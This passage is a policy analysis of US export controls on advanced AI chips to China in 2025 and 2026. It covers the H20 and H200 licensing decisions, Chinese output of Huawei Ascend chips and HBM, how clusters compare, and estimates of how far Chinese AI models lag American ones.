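The ban lasted three months. On 14 July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Fortune (2025) linked the change to a truce in the trade war between the two countries. S&P Global reported that Washington had also lifted its licence requirement for chip-design software on 2 July, and that lawmakers were asking Trump to reconsider the H20 decision. Yet the White House's AI Action Plan, published the same month, called for denying advanced AI compute to foreign adversaries.

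Washington also wanted 15% of the proceeds, but by late August it had published no regulation to collect it. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had licences but that it had shipped nothing under them. It thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. By early 2026 it had earned about $60 million under those licences.

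### A gap in the rules on Chinese subsidiaries

On 13 May 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, dropped enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) presented the decision as part of a package that also tightened controls. In that package, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

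The decision may have let more computing power through than the H20 reversal did. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee as a fellow of the Hudson Institute, explained how. The earlier rules had restricted sales to Chinese companies wherever they operated, and the Biden administration had folded those restrictions into the Diffusion Rule. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule without replacing it, Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwells, the Nvidia generation after the H200. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence. For months, then, Chinese firms may have been able to buy abroad the chips that Trump was publicly refusing to sell them. (BIS left the Diffusion Rule's formal repeal until later in 2026.)

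### What the January 2026 rule allows

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned this into a regulation, which took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

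BIS set the new thresholds for memory as well as processing to close earlier loopholes. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which stops companies from designing new chips just under the thresholds, as Nvidia had done with the H800 and H20.

The seller must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. The buyer must screen its own customers so that nobody on a restricted list can rent the chips. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment in the United States. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States first, and the US government collects 25% of the sale price as an import fee.

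The condition about delays would be hard to meet if read strictly. Nvidia said in August 2026 that it expected supply to be a bottleneck until at least the end of its 2028 fiscal year, and that memory was especially scarce. An H200 made for China uses memory that could have gone into a chip for another customer.

The volume limit caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The allowance therefore grows with American purchases, including those made before the seller applies. The limit applies to each product separately, so China could buy its full allowance of both H200s and MI325Xs. It doesn't set a target for the overall compute ratio, which also depends on Blackwells and later chips that China can't legally buy.

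BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This is a much weaker aim than keeping as large a lead as possible, which Sullivan announced as the goal in 2022. The United States would meet it with 1.1 times as much compute as China, but if compute grew fourfold a year, the lead from chips would then be less than a month.

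China had received no H200s by April 2026, according to Feith. In May the government cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). His statement also covered Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

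Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how many H200s the company sold to China. In the quarter that ended on 26 July, these sales made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million. At $20,000 to $25,000 a chip, the price Aschenbrenner gave for an H100 in 2024, that is fewer than 45,000 chips.

### Dependence as leverage

The administration's main argument for selling was that Chinese developers who rely on American chips give the United States influence over them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the idea was to sell China enough that its developers became addicted to American technology. Kessler said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".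 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, also saw the chips as a way to compete with Huawei for Chinese customers.

The dependence comes mostly from software. Programmers write AI code with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and moving that code to Huawei's chips takes time and skilled people. Chinese laboratories have little reason to move it while they can buy Nvidia chips. If they can't buy them, they have to move the code, and their engineers then improve Huawei's tools for everyone else. Jensen Huang has long complained that controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. On Nvidia's August 2025 call, according to AlphaStreet's transcript, the company also said that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy and that American technology could become the world's standard.

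The leverage is harder to use than to acquire, because chips keep working after delivery and Washington can threaten only to withhold future shipments. That threat works only if Beijing expects Washington to carry it out. Washington's actions in 2025 gave Beijing little reason to expect that. Washington reversed its H20 ban after three months, during trade talks. It also shelved a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, after Beijing threatened retaliation, according to Feith. China has leverage too, because American manufacturers need its rare earths and magnets.

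Revenue is another reason to sell, since Nvidia can spend its profits on research that keeps American chips ahead. This made some sense in August 2025, when H20 sales of up to $5 billion a quarter would have added noticeably to its income. It made much less sense a year later. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled to $96 billion, it expected to grow by about 70% in its next financial year, and it assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China. Selling H200s there was lowering its profit margin. Nvidia also couldn't make enough chips for its existing customers, so it didn't need new ones to pay for research.

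The claim that denying China chips creates a competitor is more serious, because a strong Huawei would be a lasting problem for American policy as well as for Nvidia. Feith answered that Beijing pursues self-reliance whatever Washington does, since China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls. His examples show that Chinese industries can succeed without such controls, but not whether controls speed up that success. His stronger point is that China has struggled to make advanced chips at scale.

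### The reply from Anthropic

Six days before Trump's announcement, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, warned senators against selling H200-class chips to China. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He argued that China had plenty of energy and talent and meaningfully lagged only in compute, so selling it chips would supply the one input it was short of. China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added.

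He also rejected the idea of addiction. Under a policy called "dual circulation", Beijing tries to stop relying on foreign suppliers while making other countries depend on Chinese ones. Chhabra expected Beijing to buy American chips only until China could make its own. He thought this would repeat what happened in 5G telecoms equipment, where, by his account, foreign technology filled gaps in China's supply chain until Chinese companies were strong enough to push out their rivals.

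Chhabra, whose employer competes with the Chinese developers, did not mention AI that improves AI, but his argument depends on AI advancing quickly. He told the committee that powerful AI would be built during Trump's term, and that relaxing the controls would look like "strategic folly" if progress continued at its current rate. He compared relaxing them to admitting China to the World Trade Organization.

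### What the sales would do to the lead

Feith cites IFP estimates that help explain the alarm. IFP measured output in units of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, which accounts for differences in computing power as well as number. It expected American production in 2026 to be about 6.89 million B300 equivalents and Huawei's to be between 62,000 and 160,000. If a B300 is worth roughly four H200s, importing a million H200s would give China more compute than Huawei's whole output for the year, even on the higher estimate.

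The effect on the lead depends on how much compute China already has. Feith also cites Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had taken the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. This implies a total of about two million H100 equivalents. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, so a million H200s would raise Chinese compute by about half.

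In the simple model of a steady lead, raising China's compute by a fraction *s* shortens the lag by ln(1 + *s*) / ln(*g*) years, where *g* is the yearly growth in compute. The starting ratio drops out, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of American compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, several sizes of sale have these effects:

| Chips sold | Rise in Chinese compute | American lead lost |
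|---|---|---|
| 45,000 H200s, about the most Nvidia had shipped by late July 2026 | 2% | 6 days |
| 1 million H20s | 8% | 3 weeks |
| 250,000 H200s | 12.5% | 1 month |
| 1 million H200s | 50% | 3.5 months |

The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the total depends on it. The losses would also shrink as China's compute grew, unless sales grew too. On the other hand, the table counts only processing power, so it understates the H20's value for running automated researchers.

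These figures suggest that the first H200 shipments barely mattered, but that the many more now permitted could. Smuggling mattered far more than legal H200 sales. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. That sum is nearly three times the most Nvidia could have earned from H200 sales to China in the quarter to July.

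### If superintelligence is not close

Whether three and a half months is a heavy price depends on how fast AI research moves during them.

*If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, a Brookings commentary from February 2026, argues for selling chips to China if superintelligence is not close. It draws on a Foreign Affairs article in which Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked whether AI progress would accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for a long time. If it accelerated, Sullivan and Feldman thought the technology would be hard to copy quickly, and they wanted Washington to tighten every layer of the chip controls as far as it could enforce them. The commentary accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence was a few years off and needed chips that only the United States had, because a delay of a few years would then have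 been enough to secure a permanent advantage.

The commentary argues that the condition no longer holds. Bigger training runs were bringing only modest gains, models from different companies had become hard to tell apart, and progress was coming from useful applications such as coding tools. Chinese developers were still producing capable models, one of them using only Chinese chips. Under these conditions, it argues, controls mainly shut American companies out of the biggest chip market and leave it to Chinese suppliers.

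This is the best argument for the policy because it shows when the policy would be wrong. But its factual premise, a plateau in AI progress, has held up poorly. By June, Feith was citing Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of how powerful AI hacking might become. The September estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that AI was making AI research more productive at a rising rate is also evidence against a plateau. Anyone who accepts the commentary's reasoning but expects rapid progress should be closer to the view of Sullivan, who said of the H200 decision that the United States was "literally handing away our advantage".

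The reasoning is also incomplete, because BIS's military reasons for the 2022 controls never depended on superintelligence. Brookings cites Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as saying that the controls really came from a White House belief that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Even if he is right about the motive, slower AI research doesn't remove the military reasons.

Expected timelines also affect which controls matter most. Someone who expects the decisive years to come before 2030 should care most about finished chips, since China can use them at once. Over fifteen years, chipmaking equipment matters more because, as Feith argues, it lets China make its own chips later. A long timeline is therefore a reason to worry less about sales of the H200, but not about sales of lithography machines. A long timeline also gives the leverage strategy time to work, if China cooperates.

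### Beijing's reluctance to become dependent

China has only partly cooperated. Soon after the December announcement, Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200. A headline in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) summed up his remark as China outfoxing American strategy. By February 2026, according to Brookings, Beijing had approved some imports, with conditions and limits designed to protect its drive for self-reliance. A July report in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, *엔비디아 H200 중국 출하 시작* (2026), also attributed the lack of purchases to that drive, but added that some Chinese cloud companies had begun telling partners to expect H200s soon.

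It is less clear why so few H20s were sold in the summer of 2025. Beijing wanted to help Huawei and discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips, but Washington had also not settled the terms of its 15% share, and either could be the reason.

Feith suggests other reasons for the slow start. Some officials in Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwells, and some companies may already have had access to better chips through smuggling, foreign data centres and subsidiaries abroad. If so, China refused the chips more because it had or hoped to get better ones than on principle.

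This weakens the dependence argument. Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips, so the pull that Lutnick described is real. But the Chinese government decides how many they can buy, and it can allow enough imports to relieve a shortage while reserving enough demand to support Huawei. China would then get the compute without becoming dependent on American chips. The United States can limit this by selling fewer chips, but it can't force Beijing to allow more purchases.

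Beijing's reluctance also weakens one criticism of the controls, because lifting them won't win back the market if China keeps Nvidia out even when Washington offers to sell. Huang could reply that the controls are why Beijing doesn't want to rely on American suppliers, and that a licence Washington may cancel next year does little to change its mind. That is plausible, but it means the chance to make China dependent on American chips was before 2022.

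### Bills in Congress

By June 2026 members of both parties had introduced several bills to write tighter controls into law, and the Senate Banking Committee was considering whether to take them up. The AI Overwatch Act would limit sales of the most capable chips and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving sensitive licences. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to rented chips, and the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to add technical measures to detect smuggling. Under the MATCH Act, Washington would press Japan and the Netherlands to match its controls on chipmaking equipment, and if they refused, it could use its jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology. Other bills dealt with distillation and Chinese tools in American chip plants that receive public money. Kessler told the House in July that the administration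 was also preparing further controls on AI and chips.

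## Chinese AI chips in 2025 and 2026: output, larger clusters and power

Because Beijing is reluctant to import the H200, it matters how much Chinese factories can supply instead. By the end of 2026 their output of AI chips was growing fast but still provided little compute. Most estimates put Huawei's output for the year at 1% to 4% of Nvidia's or of the whole American industry's, and the other Chinese makers together add perhaps a fifth to Huawei's figure. It is harder to say whether export controls raised or lowered that output, partly because controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment have opposite effects on it.

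### Chinese output in H100 equivalents

Chinese AI chips differ so much in computing power that simply counting them is misleading. Researchers therefore convert them into H100 equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about 1,000 trillion and counts as half an H100. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5.

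ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used this unit to add up the AI chips that Chinese companies had supplied by about the start of 2026:

| Maker | Chips | H100 equivalents | H100s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
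| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Five smaller companies | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |

The total is about 904,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei supplied more than three quarters of it. T-Head sold nearly half a million chips, but each has less than a sixth of an H100's computing power.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to make the same number of chips. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that all Chinese makers will produce 2.12 million high-end chips in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025, with Huawei making over half. If the other makers produced a total of one million, and their chips were no better than those in ChinaTalk's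 count, they would add about 170,000 H100 equivalents. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips that year, according to CFR, which would equal about 78,000 H100s.

DIGITIMES puts the Chinese share of the world market at about 13%, measured by number of chips rather than computing power. Nvidia was on course to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, four times as many as Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that those Nvidia chips have the computing power of 23 million H100s.

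### Why estimates for the same year differ

Feith's figures for 2026, 6.89 million B300 equivalents from American companies against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, imply a wider gap than the ones Anthropic had used a month before his testimony. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on the competition with China, has Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Converting everything to H100s, at four to a B300, makes the estimates easier to compare:

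| Estimate | Huawei's 2026 output, in H100s | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, cited by Feith | 250,000 to 640,000 | American production | 1 to 2% |
| CFR, median case | about 640,000 | Nvidia | under 3% |
| CFR, high case, cited by Anthropic | about 1.3 million | Nvidia | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 880,000 | Nvidia | under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese-made HBM only | about 120,000 | Nvidia | 0.5% |

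Anthropic's percentages come from a scenario that CFR deliberately made generous to Huawei. CFR's median case assumes a million Huawei chips in 2026 and gives a 2027 share of 1%, not 2%. Anthropic didn't mention that it was using the high case, though that case is less favorable to its argument that China is far behind.

Feith's numbers were several months old, from IFP's October 2025 paper *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* They also compare Chinese output with a larger total, because they count Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's in American production. Even so, Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's output is above the top of IFP's range.

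Output figures are confusing partly because some count dies rather than chips. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a 910C contains two, so the plan would yield at most 800,000 chips of that type.

Estimates of China's AI chip output differ mainly in whether they include chips that Huawei assembled from foreign parts. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone. Many of Huawei's chips contained memory from Samsung or SK Hynix and dies that TSMC had made for Huawei through an intermediary, in breach of the controls. Both figures could be roughly right if the department meant only chips made entirely in China.

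Epoch AI estimates that of Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, 430,000 would use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, 80,000 would use a newer type of smuggled HBM, and 240,000 would use HBM made in China. The remaining 750,000 would use a slower kind of memory that China makes in quantity. Without the chips that use foreign memory, Huawei's output would be the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or 2% of Nvidia's output. The chips with Chinese HBM alone would amount to 0.5%.

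These percentages measure arithmetic performance, so they somewhat understate how useful Huawei's chips are for running models, where memory speed often matters more. Epoch AI guesses a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950, which reads memory at 4 terabytes a second. A B300 costs about $40,000 and reads at 8 terabytes a second, so the two would offer the same memory speed per dollar. But Nvidia's software gets more out of its chips than Huawei's does. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although its specifications imply 77%.

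### Lithography and yield

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's newest processors, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints the finest layers in several slightly offset passes on older deep ultraviolet machines. Every extra pass takes time on an expensive machine and creates another chance for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser than its current best.

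TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reports that the firm took apart a phone processor and found that it was made on SMIC's newest process. TechInsights concluded that the process worked for phones but would not be viable for AI chips. AI chips are harder to make because they are larger. Defects fall roughly at random on a silicon wafer, so the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially as its area grows. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone die with a yield of 70%, meaning that 70% of the dies work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work.

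Huawei's 950 has less processing power than the older 910C, which CFR took as a sign that Huawei was struggling. The same formula helps explain why Huawei accepted a weaker chip, since smaller dies let it make more of them. Each 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them from TSMC. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and Huawei expected to rely on SMIC for them. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones, so the smaller design gets roughly twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

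SMIC's capacity is probably not the tightest limit on Ascend output. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's output of advanced wafers at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and thought Ascend chips needed at most 20,000 a month. With dies of 400 square millimetres and a 35% yield, 20,000 wafers give about a million working dies a month, enough for six million two-die chips a year. Huawei is also building its own factories, which The Decoder reports could rival SMIC's capacity. But the Hindustan Times reported late in 2026 that SMIC's capacity was still limited and growing slowly. Phones and other companies' AI chips also compete for the same wafers. If SMIC's yields are well below 35%, wafers could become the limit again.

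### Memory

HBM is the tightest limit on output. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it, mostly from Samsung, in the months before the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for one to two million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese suppliers, mainly ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT).

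CXMT makes ordinary memory well, but HBM needs thousands of tiny vertical wires between the stacked dies, and one bad connection can ruin the whole stack. A Russian report, *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), relays figures from the South Korean newspaper Chosun for CXMT's eight-layer HBM3, a type that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. According to those figures, 25 to 30% of the stacks worked when first made and about 70% of those passed the final tests, for an overall yield of about 18 to 21%.

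CXMT nevertheless moved on to the next type, HBM3E. In October 2026 Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cited two people familiar with the plans, who put the yield at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3 in tests. Chinese chipmakers still wanted it, since smuggled HBM could cost several times the normal price, and Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50%.

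Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found in November that no Chinese company could yet produce HBM in volume. *Escape Velocity*, by the analyst firm Futurum, gives a more hopeful view, putting China only one generation behind and calling the gap "one cycle, not one decade". That fairly describes the types of memory CXMT offers, though not how much it can make. CXMT has moved fast, as Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (2025) reported that it was still making HBM2.

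Low yields also leave room for quick improvement. If CXMT raised its yield from 20% to SK Hynix's 70%, it would get 3.5 times as much HBM from the same wafers. It has money to spend on raising yields, since it earned $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026 after a loss the year before. But most of that came from ordinary memory, so CXMT has a commercial reason to keep its wafers there unless the government or its customers make HBM worthwhile.

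Huawei has designed its 950 chip around the HBM shortage. Processing a prompt takes mostly arithmetic, while generating the answer word by word takes constant reading from memory. Huawei therefore makes one version of the 950 for processing prompts, with slower memory that CXMT can supply, and saves its HBM for the version that generates answers. Half of the Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 are the prompt-processing version.

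### CloudMatrix against NVL72

Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack, close enough for copper cables to carry data between them at 900 gigabytes a second per chip. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with optical links between racks, at 400 gigabytes a second per chip. In both systems, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed.

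The table shows how much compute the extra chips provide, along with their price and power use. The compute figures use ChinaTalk's conversion rates. The prices use Epoch AI's rough figures for the newer Ascend 950 and the B300, and cover only the chips. The power figures are analysts' rough estimates from 2025.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 with B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Compute, in H100s | 295 | 180 |
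| HBM stacks | 3,072 | 576 |
| Power | about 560 kW | about 145 kW |
| Power per H100 of compute | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW |
| Price of the chips | $7.7 million | $2.9 million |
| Price per H100 of compute | $26,000 | $16,000 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix provides about 1.6 times as much compute as Nvidia's system but draws nearly four times the power, so each calculation takes about 2.4 times as much energy. At the 60% performance that DeepSeek measured, each calculation takes about three times as much energy, and the lead in total compute shrinks to 1.3 times. The CloudMatrix has no lead in total compute over the newer NVL72 with B300s, each worth about four H100s.

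Running a CloudMatrix for a year takes about 2.8 million kilowatt-hours more than doing the same work on NVL72s. At an assumed Chinese price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs around $225,000, or 3% of the price of the chips. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* predicts that China will accept higher power use and weaker chips in return for control over its supply. On these figures, the extra power adds less to the cost than the chips do, since the chips cost about 60% more for the same compute.

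China would also have little trouble supplying the power. At the CloudMatrix's efficiency, Huawei's entire 2026 chip output would draw about 1.7 gigawatts, less than half a percent of the generating capacity China added in 2024. Much of that added capacity was wind and solar, though, which don't run all the time.

China can use larger clusters to make up for weaker chips only as far as its chip supply allows. To match Nvidia's 2026 output with 910Cs, it would need about 44 gigawatts of power, which it could build, and about 30 million chips, 20 times what Huawei can make. Those chips would need 240 million HBM stacks, 18 times China's stockpile. Huawei's larger clusters use up HBM, China's scarcest input, because a CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many stacks as an NVL72 to do 1.6 times the work. CFR calculated that even under very generous production assumptions, Huawei would make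 fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia made almost 300,000 comparable racks.

A large cluster still has some value to a country with few chips, because it lets the country use many of them on one model. But grouping chips doesn't increase the country's total compute, and the chips in the cluster are unavailable for other uses.

Huawei planned a much larger system for the end of 2026, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei can no longer let every chip communicate at full speed at this size. It groups the chips into racks of 64 and blocks of 1,024, and data crossing between distant blocks may hit congestion. The design suits mixture-of-experts models because the chips running them exchange very small messages. These models divide their parameters into many small groups and use only a few for each word. For other work, performance depends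 on software that keeps related calculations close together. Huawei hasn't published the figures outsiders need to judge the network, and nobody has shown results from large commercial jobs.

### Whether the controls drove self-reliance

Critics say that the controls made China's existing goal of chip self-sufficiency more urgent. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued in 2026 that they had "supercharged" the quest for self-sufficiency. Its evidence includes Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei's claim to Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. China's spending on chipmaking equipment also rose by more than half in early 2025.

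China's drive for chip self-reliance is older than the controls. Its national chip investment fund dates from 2014 and its Made in China 2025 strategy from 2015. The Semiconductor Industry Association puts state support for the industry from 2014 to 2030 at well over $150 billion. Anthropic uses these dates to argue that the controls did not cause the drive. The dates do show that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance without the controls, but not that it would have moved as fast.

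Huawei's history gives the critics better evidence. TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 until 2020, when the US cut off Huawei's access. Huawei, China's best AI chip designer, had no pressing reason to help SMIC improve before then, but SMIC became its only legal manufacturer for advanced chips. An American control therefore did push Huawei towards Chinese factories, two years before the rules on AI chips. But Huawei still preferred foreign manufacturing when it could get it, and went on to obtain 2.9 million dies from TSMC illicitly.

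The 2022 rules increased demand for Huawei's chips, since few Chinese AI companies would have chosen them while they could buy Nvidia's best. The increase was gradual because Nvidia's weakened chips kept much of the market until April 2025. According to the Hindustan Times, Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* puts all Chinese suppliers at 41% of the AI server market that year. Beijing also contributed to the shift toward Chinese chips by discouraging purchases of the H20 and H200 after Washington allowed them.

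More customers should also improve Huawei's software, because demanding users expose its faults. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's software improved this way. To attract customers, Huawei has published much of its software and given the 950 hardware support for the programming method that CUDA uses. The effect has been small so far. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but it couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

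The controls on equipment have the opposite effect, because they limit what Huawei can make for its new customers. James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that access to advanced manufacturing equipment, rather than a lack of processors, was the fundamental constraint on Chinese production. If Huawei had been free to use TSMC's newest process and buy Korean HBM, it would almost certainly have made many more chips, and more powerful ones, giving China more compute but making it less self-reliant. Critics and defenders of the controls often misunderstand each other because Chinese chipmakers can hold a larger share of the market even when the total is smaller.

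Production figures for 2024 and 2025 are poor evidence that controls backfired, because Huawei's rise in output from about 507,000 chips to about 800,000 relied heavily on TSMC's dies and Korean memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 about a million of Huawei's 1.5 million chips would have memory from Chinese factories. That is real progress in self-reliance, made while Huawei's compute was still under 4% of Nvidia's.

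The critics' case is strongest where Washington restricted finished chips but left the tools for making them on sale, because this gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and lets them buy the equipment to supply it. Tom's Hardware reported in 2024, in *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*, that Applied Materials and Lam Research had received American licences to supply tools for CXMT's HBM. Huawei's plan to stack processors vertically requires machines that bond one die directly on top of another, and these were still mostly uncontrolled in 2026. China accounted for about 27% of sales at Besi, the Dutch company that leads in one type of these machines, in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter.

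Even there, the protected market helps only temporarily if the tools run out before the technology catches up. American Affairs describes a growing push to replace foreign tools with Chinese ones, which it now attributes more to the AI contest than to earlier goals. Chinese toolmakers have made progress with bonding and polishing machines but not with EUV. The reported EUV prototypes are probably far from working tools, according to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026).

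### Self-sufficiency and parity

China could become self-sufficient in AI chips long before it matches American output, because self-sufficiency depends only on the share of its chips that are made domestically. UBS, a bank, expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. China could reach that share and still have a severe shortage. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told The Cipher Brief that Ren's target of 70% by 2028 might be achievable for older components but was not credible for the processors that train AI.

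Parity is further away. CEIAS puts Chinese processor manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC and CXMT three to four years behind its foreign rivals. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's and does not expect Huawei to close the gap this decade. Huawei should bring vertical stacking to its Ascend chips in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack better processors. A working Chinese EUV machine or much better HBM yields would change these dates, though better yields alone would still leave Huawei with weaker chips.

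The compounding-lead argument depends on all the compute Chinese developers can use, including foreign chips. If they had to rely on Huawei, and the compute ratio settled at Epoch AI's 25 to 1, they would lag by 28 months, assuming that compute grows fourfold a year. ChinaTalk estimated that China could actually use 2.8 million H100 equivalents in 2026, about a sixth of the compute it estimated for everyone else, which implies a lag of about 15 months. Chinese-designed chips made up only a third of the 2.8 million. The rest were foreign chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled or rented.

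## How Chinese developers stayed close with less compute, 2025 to 2026

Most measurements in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the American ones, less than the 15 months implied by ChinaTalk's count of compute. To come that close, Chinese developers must have got roughly two and a half to four times as much out of their chips as the simple model allows, or had more chips than ChinaTalk counted.

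### Four months or eight

Much of the testing compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which are available only through the developer. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, so the gap between open and closed models is a fair proxy for the gap between Chinese and American ones.

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmark tests into a single index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests, some of them private. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking, as does the newest result in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

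| Source and date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
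| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 |

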